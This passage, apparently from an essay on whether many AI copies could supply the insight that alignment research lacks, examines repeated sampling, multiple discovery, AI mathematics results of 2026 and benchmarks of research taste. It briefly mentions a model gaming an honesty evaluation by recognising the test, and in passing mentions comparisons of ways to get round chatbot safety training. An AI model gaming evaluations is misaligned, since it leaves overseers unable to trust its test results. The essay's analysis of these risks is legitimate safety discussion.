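In the last row, *p* is zero and no number of attempts helps. This is the strongest form of the objection from insight. For a language model, though, *p* is hardly ever exactly zero, because the model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write the right paper. In practice, *p* has to be large enough that the model is likely to succeed within the number of attempts somebody can afford.

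Being able to check partial progress can matter far more than the number of copies working on a problem. Suppose an idea takes ten steps, and a copy gets each step right one time in a hundred. Getting all ten right in a single attempt would take about 10^20 attempts on average. But if someone can check each step before the copies start on the next, each step takes about 100 attempts on average, or 1,000 in all.

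The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a large workforce adds before a deadline. If one researcher-year counts as one attempt, a human field of 500 people makes 5,000 attempts in ten years, and an AI workforce equivalent to 100,000 researchers makes 100,000 in one year. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the idea, the human field has a 5% chance of success and the AI workforce has a 63% chance. If the idea is a thousand times rarer, the AI workforce has a 0.1% chance. For the same chance of success, the AI workforce can reach ideas about 20 times rarer than the human field can, which is valuable if the missing idea falls in that range.

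Real problems differ enormously in *p*, and using an average overstates how many would be solved. Suppose a tenth of the problems in a field have a *p* of 1 in 10, another tenth have 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in 10 billion. The average *p* is about 1.1%, and with that average the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each problem would solve 67% of them, but they would solve only 17%. A thousand attempts would solve 27%, and 10,000 would solve 37%. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds ten percentage points, so 20 times as many attempts would add about 13.

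Attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, come in 100 batches, and the attempts in a batch follow the same plan and succeed or fail together. That leaves only 100 independent attempts, and the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 1%. Agents that read one another's notes may drift towards the same plan.

### What repeated attempts by language models have shown

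Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let language models make up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several sets of mathematics and programming problems. The models are now long out of date, but the experiment measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, over an unusually wide range of attempt counts. On programming-contest problems, the coverage of Google's small Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

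Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, as it would if *p* varied over many powers of ten. Brown and colleagues fitted the curve

coverage ≈ exp(*ak*^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are negative whenever coverage starts low and rises. A curve of this shape always approaches 100%, so a good fit is no evidence that every problem is within reach. Drawn through Gemma-2B's first and last results, it would reach 50% coverage only after about 400 million attempts per problem.

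The eight models of the older Pythia family solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. Failing 10,000 times at a problem shows only that *p* is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the models might have succeeded with more attempts. Still, Gemma-2B, which had better training, solved problems that a Pythia model six times its size did not solve in 10,000 attempts.

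With more attempts, the share of a set of mathematics problems that a tiny Pythia model solved rose from 0.27% to 57%, but some of that gain may be luck, because an attempt counted as correct if its final answer was right. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by a stronger model to easier problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but they did not check Pythia's solutions this way. A new scientific theory is much harder to guess than a number.

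### Whether training can put an idea within reach

Developers can also try to raise *p* by training the model further. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started a dispute over whether this teaches a model anything new. It compared trained models with their base models and found that the base models could already produce all the reasoning the trained ones used. Training made good reasoning more reliable but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all.

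Training can make a model better with one attempt per problem but worse with many. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. Training raises the rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt at each, the trained model does far better. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model never solves the second.

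Researchers at Nvidia soon reported that longer training on more varied tasks did let a model solve problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) has since described a more deliberate method. It uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. The method improved results for base models from three families, both with one attempt and with 256.

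So the limit reported in 2025 was not fixed. But the new reasoning came from a teacher, which can't supply an idea that nobody has had. A test of 256 attempts also only roughly measures what a model cannot do, since on a problem with a *p* of 1 in 1,000, all 256 attempts would fail 77% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can also find new ideas without a teacher. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go entirely by playing against itself and soon surpassed what people knew about the game. But every game gave it a clear win or loss to learn from, and alignment theorists have no comparable feedback.

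Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, recounts how OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gives most of the credit to the underlying model. He told Patel that parallel agents are less efficient than a single agent with all the context. 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese report on the interview, quotes his estimate that the multi-agent set-up contributed at most 10%. That is a rough personal judgement, but it fits the arithmetic. When *p* is small, raising the chance of success per attempt a hundredfold helps as much as running a hundred times as many copies. Next year's model may therefore find an idea that no copy of this year's model can reach.

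### Ideas that several people had

The history of science gives some reason to think that *p* is seldom close to zero. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 17 had four. Independent discoveries should be very rare if great ideas depended on one particular genius.

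The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that Merton's counts look much like the result of chance. If 1,000 blindfolded people each grab an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples, then on average 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one, 184 will have two, 61 will have three and 15 will have four. For any single apple, this is the coverage formula with a *p* of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 attempts. If science works even roughly like this, more than a third of the discoveries within reach at any time go unmade because too few people are looking, and a much larger workforce would find most of them.

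But more attempts help only once an idea's groundwork exists. Newton and Leibniz both had analytic geometry, which turns curves into equations and was only a few decades old. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population. Hiring more mathematicians a few centuries earlier would hardly have produced calculus. Multiple discoveries show that *p* can be quite high once the groundwork exists, but they are poor evidence about ideas whose groundwork is missing. Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out everything that only one person discovered, and historians sometimes doubt that the people listed together really found the same thing.

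Einstein's work fits this mixed picture. By 1905 Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity, so physicists might well have reached it soon without him. General relativity depended more on him. Even so, the mathematician David Hilbert was close to the final equations in November 1915, a few months after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem. A very able person could nearly finish the theory once Einstein had spent years working out what it should look like.

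Every copy of an AI model has learned from much the same literature, including most of the recent advances. If that literature already contains the groundwork for a missing idea, thousands of copies can build on it, as Leibniz did with calculus, and running more of them should help a good deal. Otherwise they have to build the groundwork first, and their chances depend on whether they can tell sound steps from unsound ones.

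### Recognising the right attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which one. Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama model on mathematics problems and found that going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick out the right answers without a checker, by taking the most common answer or the one that another model scored highest. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer fails when the correct one appears only once in a thousand attempts.

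Suppose one AI-written paper in 10,000 contains the missing idea, and reviewers always approve that paper but also approve 1% of the others by mistake. Out of 10,000 papers, they approve about 100 wrong ones and the right one. Out of a million, they approve about 10,000 wrong ones and 100 right ones. The proportion stays the same however many papers are written, so an approved paper becomes more trustworthy only if the reviewing or the papers improve.

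Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking that produces it. Relativity required a large conceptual leap, but astronomers could test it against the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight. Without such a test, a field can overlook an idea it already has. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but most biologists ignored them until other botanists got similar results in 1900.

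Yudkowsky's example of a simple idea that AI researchers lacked for decades is the rectified linear unit, a part of a neural network that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Networks that use it are much easier to train than those that use the more complicated function researchers had preferred. But Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a network in 1969, about forty years before it became standard. Computers were then too slow for the large networks in which it helps most, so even a researcher who tried it might not have seen its value.

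## What AI results in mathematics and algorithms show

Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check proofs written in Lean. An AI company can therefore let its models make a huge number of attempts and keep the few that work. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is the best evidence so far that AI effort can make up for insight that humans lack.

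### Generate, score, repeat

An early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. One of its targets was the cap set problem. Take a grid with three positions in each dimension and choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line. FunSearch looked for programs that build such sets:

1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple first attempt.
2. A language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one.
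3. A computer runs the new program, rejects it if the set breaks the rule, and otherwise counts the points.
4. Good programs go into a database, and the process returns to step 2.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. It wrote around a million programs per run, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. Nearly all of the programs were useless, but scoring them took very little compute.

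DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) used the same loop with stronger models and let them rewrite whole programs instead of one short function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. The stronger models also needed far fewer attempts. By DeepMind's own comparison, FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve could work with thousands.

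Both systems need a score that distinguishes a poor attempt from a slightly better one. Some questions don't provide one, such as the open question of whether the ranks of elliptic curves have a limit. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A search could keep finding record curves without settling whether ranks have a limit, because no single curve can show that there is none.

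### Navier–Stokes and the 10,000 agents

The results of 2026 went beyond searches of this kind. In May an AI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the proof used ideas from a distant field, and related techniques appeared in other work within days. Fortune (2026) reported that in July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. In August OpenAI published ten results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the company's figures to mean that each problem used less than $2,000 of tokens, but pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

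OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof from September is the most relevant case for a plan that relies on thousands of copies. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to speed up without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or "blowup". The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's agents proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

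OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few easier problems. The work started on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The agents all ran a new internal model, and they could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

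Nearly 100 agents then solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. OpenAI's staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

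The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. At 2.9 million tokens per researcher-workday, that is 45,000 workdays, or about 180 researcher-years. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens per second. At that speed, one agent would have needed a century to write all 130 billion. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.

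The agents built on a strategy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most specialists were using computer simulations to search for singularities, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods in his 2021 dissertation that needed no computer. The pair used them to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a messy outside force, while the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

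Two people came up with the unfashionable idea, and the agents completed the work it made possible. As in many multiple discoveries, others were close too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been following the same strategy for about a year with the help of several AI models. Progress was slow until 15 August, when, as Scientific American reports, they used the strategy to show that the Euler equations blow up. Their version, unlike OpenAI's, includes an outside force. They had checked their proof in Lean by 22 August.

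The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work the two did with OpenAI's own models. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of that work before it was public, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It recognises that their result on the Euler equations with an outside force came first. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider worry of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning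 that competition among AI companies could damage the subject.

The dispute makes it harder to tell how much of the approach the agents found themselves, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. The rumour alone helped, because it suggested to OpenAI that problems of this kind were within reach.

### One agent and one prompt

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and says a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the results (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used about as many tokens as successful ones, the whole run used between 4 and 80 billion, fewer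 than were used on Navier–Stokes alone.

OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The roughly 234 full solutions cover 6% of the problems it posed. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, and 14 other proofs needed repairs.

One of the October papers dealt with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. It concerns the zeros of a certain function, which are the inputs at which the function equals zero. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and according to the hypothesis, they are all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region at each edge. The new proof excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. It was an exception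 to the one-prompt procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it took far more computing power than the others.

Six weeks later Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the full hypothesis. The announcement on 20 November consisted of a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026). A Lean version posted five days later had only 76,000 lines, so most of the first one was unnecessary. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By his account, an expert set the direction, as OpenAI's staff had done for Navier–Stokes, and the model then went further than he could have gone alone.

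### How many famous problems fell

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the whole wave by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them and then counting how many were resolved in each period. In the six months to early December, 32 of the top 100 fell. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On this list, mathematics was moving at least 68 times faster than its average over those 34 years.

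Counterexamples, which are single cases that break a conjecture, were a minority of the AI results, even though a computer can search for them much as FunSearch did. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release had a similar share, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results, and most of the rest were general proofs.

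A problem needs a name and a settled statement before hundreds of papers can mention it, so the list can't measure progress on questions that nobody has managed to state. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs, but it also lists only specific questions. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs of 90 of its 500 problems in the October release.

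A safety plan also shouldn't assume a 68-fold speedup on any particular problem. The count includes whichever problems happened to be solved, whereas a safety plan usually needs answers to particular ones. In October the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in his lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026) that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing power. In September OpenAI set its agents to work on six Millennium problems and solved one, although it moved agents off the other five before they had worked on them for as long.

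### Numbers, longer thinking or a better model

Better models seem to explain more of the 2026 results than the number of copies does. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and that in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI already had plenty of chips in 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's models that year produced as many tokens every ten minutes as the agents later used on Navier–Stokes. If the number of copies mattered most, a company could have obtained many of the 2026 results a year earlier by running thousands of copies of the models it had.

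The October release also counts against the idea that hard problems need many agents, because nearly every result came from a single agent. Copies still mattered, since they let OpenAI try 4,000 problems at once. Giving each copy its own problem produces more results, provided somebody has already stated that many problems, whereas the purpose of giving every copy the same problem is to solve something that one copy can't.

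The Navier–Stokes result is the strongest evidence that using many agents helps. The agents tried many approaches, some of them contradictory, and passed on what they learned. No single agent could have written a century's worth of text in the time available. But OpenAI added agents at the same time as it gave them the Euler proof, shared ideas between groups and, partway through, switched to a better-trained version of the model. Noam Brown's figure of at most 10% for the multi-agent set-up is therefore only a guess. OpenAI could test it by rerunning the same model from the same starting material, once with 100 agents and once with one.

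*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) made such comparisons on other tasks, giving single agents and teams the same computing budget. On a financial analysis task that splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. The models are now old and neither task was mathematics, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the pattern suggests one reason a team might have helped with Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI could divide into four versions and many approaches.

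Copies of a model share blind spots, which also limits how much adding more copies helps. Litt told Epoch AI in early 2026 that models were less diverse than human mathematicians and could solve overlapping sets of problems, though later models solve far more.

Longer thinking is the hardest explanation to separate from the other two. The October proof about the Riemann hypothesis apparently needed much more computing power than an ordinary result, which suggests that extra effort helps solve harder problems. The proof doesn't show whether that effort has to go into one long line of thought or can be split among many agents. The answer determines whether a laboratory's safety plan should call for more copies or faster ones.

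### Proving theorems and asking questions

People had posed all of these problems in advance. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that the deepest work in mathematics is choosing questions and founding new fields. He wrote this in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but neither proof refutes his argument.

He argues that exhaustive search can't find good mathematical questions because there are too many possible ones. A single line of a journal page can hold more different mathematical statements than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but couldn't tell which ones matter, would not reach a famous problem before the stars burned out. Judging each question wouldn't help either, because there are too many to consider even briefly. Mathematicians somehow go almost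 straight to the good questions.

Ord tries to quantify this by arguing that a yes/no question contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it, so much of the work may lie in finding the question. But bits measure the length of a statement, not how hard it is to prove. Bernhard Riemann's question, for example, fits on one line but took 167 years to answer.

Ord's examples of new fields are more convincing. Probability theory, the geometry of curved spaces and the geometry of fractals all gave mathematicians new questions. He thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Unlike calculus, these ideas apparently didn't depend on mathematics that had yet to be developed. People might have found them sooner if more of them had explored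 directions that looked pointless. This suggests that a large workforce would help, provided it can recognize a valuable idea when it finds one.

Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI will ever do this, and that without a good measure of a question's quality, developers have no obvious way to train models to ask better ones. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Brown similarly conceded in August that OpenAI's Astra was not building new branches of mathematics.

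Tao's view is close to Ord's. He calls problem solving a stand-in for more valuable long-term goals, one that worked well while proofs were scarce. Litt, who is more confident about AI, assumes that systems will soon surpass people at most or all aspects of mathematics. He worries that human understanding could still stall because universities and journals reward the wrong things.

Dwarkesh Patel gives more weight to the trend. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says fast progress in mathematics is a major reason he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, the gap Ord describes won't last long. But AI development, like mathematics, has many tasks that a computer can score, so fast progress in both wouldn't show how quickly AI will learn to choose questions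 where no score exists.

The AI proofs do contain some new ideas. The most striking is in the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can approximate the best solution even slightly better than today's methods do. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which are ways of writing information so that a few random checks can reveal errors. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists use, whereas she had expected a proof to use a more natural one.

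Other proofs avoid an obstacle that had blocked earlier work. One concerns whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. People had been stuck because they could not define the whole numbers in a suitable way using only fractions. The model's argument does not need such a definition, and it relies on two other results from the same release. By its own description, the October proof about the Riemann hypothesis is less original, and its main contribution is making two existing methods work together.

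Models can also use known ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He recognised it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Few people know both areas well enough to try that, but a model has been trained on the literature of both.

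These examples partly answer the objection from insight. The 2026 results are good evidence that when alignment researchers can state a problem but lack a tool to solve it, AI could invent one or borrow one from another field. They are much weaker evidence that AI could solve a problem nobody knows how to state.

### In a field without a proof checker

Tao says mathematics suited AI so well because anyone can verify a proof objectively, the work needs no physical experiments, and there is a large, high-quality literature to learn from. AI companies therefore put mathematics ahead of subjects that lack one of these features. Much of alignment research also happens entirely on computers, but its literature is small, and many of its conclusions cannot be checked objectively.

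Some parts of alignment should benefit almost directly. Researchers can ask AI for proofs about a training method, or for a faster algorithm that does the same job as an existing one. They can also run a loop like AlphaEvolve's on a measurable task, such as finding goals planted in a model. The danger is that a high score on some tasks may not reflect real success. A model could score well on honesty by recognising the test, whereas a high score on the cap set problem requires a large set, because a program can check every point.

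Errors would also last longer in alignment research. Mistakes are unusually easy to prove in mathematics, and 17 of the 372 results needed repair or withdrawal within days of the October release. People might believe an equally flawed alignment argument for years.

Mathematicians can also rely on a result before they understand it. When Aaronson wrote about the October proofs, people had understood almost none of them, but a Lean certificate made him fairly sure that the Unique Games Conjecture was true. Buckmaster called the first proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", but it was correct. But alignment researchers often need to understand why a method works on today's model to judge whether it will work on the next one.

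Even in mathematics, people must check that the formal statement in Lean means what they intended. This is fairly easy for the October result on the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function. Nobody has a comparable definition of an AI system that reliably does what its users intend. Until someone writes one, a Lean proof can show only that a system has some narrower property, and people must judge whether that property is the one they need.

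## Research taste: who chooses what to work on

Judging which property of an AI system is worth proving takes research taste. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, defines it as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions". This definition is too broad for a single test, but it includes at least four skills that researchers can test separately.

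A research team might want to know whether a model has hidden goals. Someone has already chosen this problem by deciding that hidden goals are a more serious danger than, say, a model that flatters its users. The team then has to rank its ideas, such as reading the model's internal activity or tempting it to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved. It can skip an experiment if someone can predict the result. After three weeks of weak results, the team has to decide whether to stop.

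### What poor choices cost

Suppose one research direction in 200 works, and each takes one experiment to test. A team that picks at random needs 200 experiments on average to find one that works. If a team's taste is good enough that one in 20 of its choices works, it needs only 20. So 1,000 copies that choose at random would find working directions at the same rate as 100 copies with that taste.

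When researchers' work overlaps, it takes even more copies to make up for worse taste. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so making up for a tenfold difference in taste takes 100 times as many copies.

Knowing when to stop an experiment can save almost as much time as choosing well. Suppose a full experiment takes ten weeks, but a good researcher can recognise a failure after two. The team that picks at random then needs about 408 weeks of experiments instead of 2,000, and the team with better taste needs 48 instead of 200. But a team that habitually stops early may also drop the direction that would have worked.

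### Ideas on paper and ideas in practice

Even experts find it hard to rank ideas that nobody has carried out. In one study, experts rated ideas for language model research from an AI agent as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas worked. They gave 43 researchers one anonymous idea each, chosen at random within their preferred topics. The AI had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

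The average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.4 out of ten before the experiments to 3.4 afterward, while that of the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant, but the final lead of the human ideas was not when each idea counted once. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's AI, though the finding about the human judges is less dated. For most measures, their scores before the experiments were only weakly related to the scores afterward.

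In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared research proposals from newer models with what people went on to publish. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They checked how many of the ideas in papers from 2026 also appeared in the proposals and, as a baseline, measured how often the 2026 papers shared ideas with one another. The proposals' overlap with the papers was only 18% of that baseline.

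The agents often found the same problems as the human researchers but seldom proposed the same approach. In a blind review, experts scored the agents' proposals a little below the human papers for presentation (58 vs. 63 out of 100) and well below them for expected chance of success (50 vs. 71). Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest on expected success, at 47, which is some evidence that they were not good ideas people had missed.

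Matching what people publish is a doubtful measure of taste, though, because an original researcher would also match few papers. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the worst ratings from the reviewers. Most of the models were also small or cheap, and the reviewers were guessing whether ideas would succeed, something the experts in Si and colleagues' study did badly.

AI judges also have trouble ranking ideas. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. According to Zhong and colleagues, the judges rated unsound ideas as sound. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to a test's set-up can produce very different verdicts on novelty.

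### Predicting results and choosing experiments

AI does better when it has to predict a measurable result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past comparisons and let it search older papers. On 45 pairs about language models, it picked the winner 29 times. Groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, got 22 right, about as many as guessing would. Using only the best expert's answers on each topic would have raised that to 27.

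On the full test of 1,585 pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 without the training was right 52% of the time. If the trained system were as accurate at choosing research directions, which is a generous assumption, it would accept 77% of the good directions and 23% of the bad ones. If one direction in 200 is good, about one in 60 of those it accepts would be good. Adding a second, independent filter of the same quality would raise that to about one in 19, but a second judgment from the same model would hardly be independent.

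*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose a whole series of experiments. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the result. This separates taste from programming skill. The study used eight tasks in AI development, each with a limit of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

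Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions.

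The models were worse than the best experts at interpreting results. Those experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. More thinking may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model keep thinking while it waited for results, it began to write down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the data are also consistent with no gain.

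AI looks much better in TasteVal than in IdeaTaste, probably in part because the models in TasteVal get a score after each experiment and can adjust their approach. The agents in IdeaTaste had only the literature to guide them. TasteVal also included the strongest models available.

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tested idea generation and experiments together, two leading models each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the improvement reported in a recent paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Poor choice of direction is only part of the explanation, because newer models that apparently remembered the paper also fell short. A test against a single paper also can't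 show how often AI finds a good direction of its own.

### Choosing the problem

Choosing what to work on is the research skill that matters most for a safety plan, but it has the least evidence. TasteVal and the test by Wen and colleagues both give the model its problem, so neither tests whether it can choose one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with a leading political scientist on both choosing questions and designing studies. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

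*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while another experienced researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. One reader objected that neither the researchers nor the model could form a considered opinion, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model apparently could not search the web.

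The benchmark also measures agreement with the field rather than whether proposals succeed. Researchers can agree about a proposal and be wrong, as majority votes often were in Wen and colleagues' test. A model with better taste than the field would score badly wherever the two disagreed.

### Learning taste from results

People develop taste partly by trying things and seeing what works. A researcher who finishes five projects a year sees 150 outcomes in a 30-year career. If 1,000 copies of an AI each finish one short experiment a week, they produce about 50,000 outcomes a year, and a developer can train one model on all of them. This is the best argument that AI will soon have good taste, at least where results come back quickly.

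Some evidence suggests that models can learn to predict which research ideas will succeed. Training on Wen and colleagues' 6,000 examples raised a model's accuracy from about 50% to about 75%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past results can match or beat leading models at this task.

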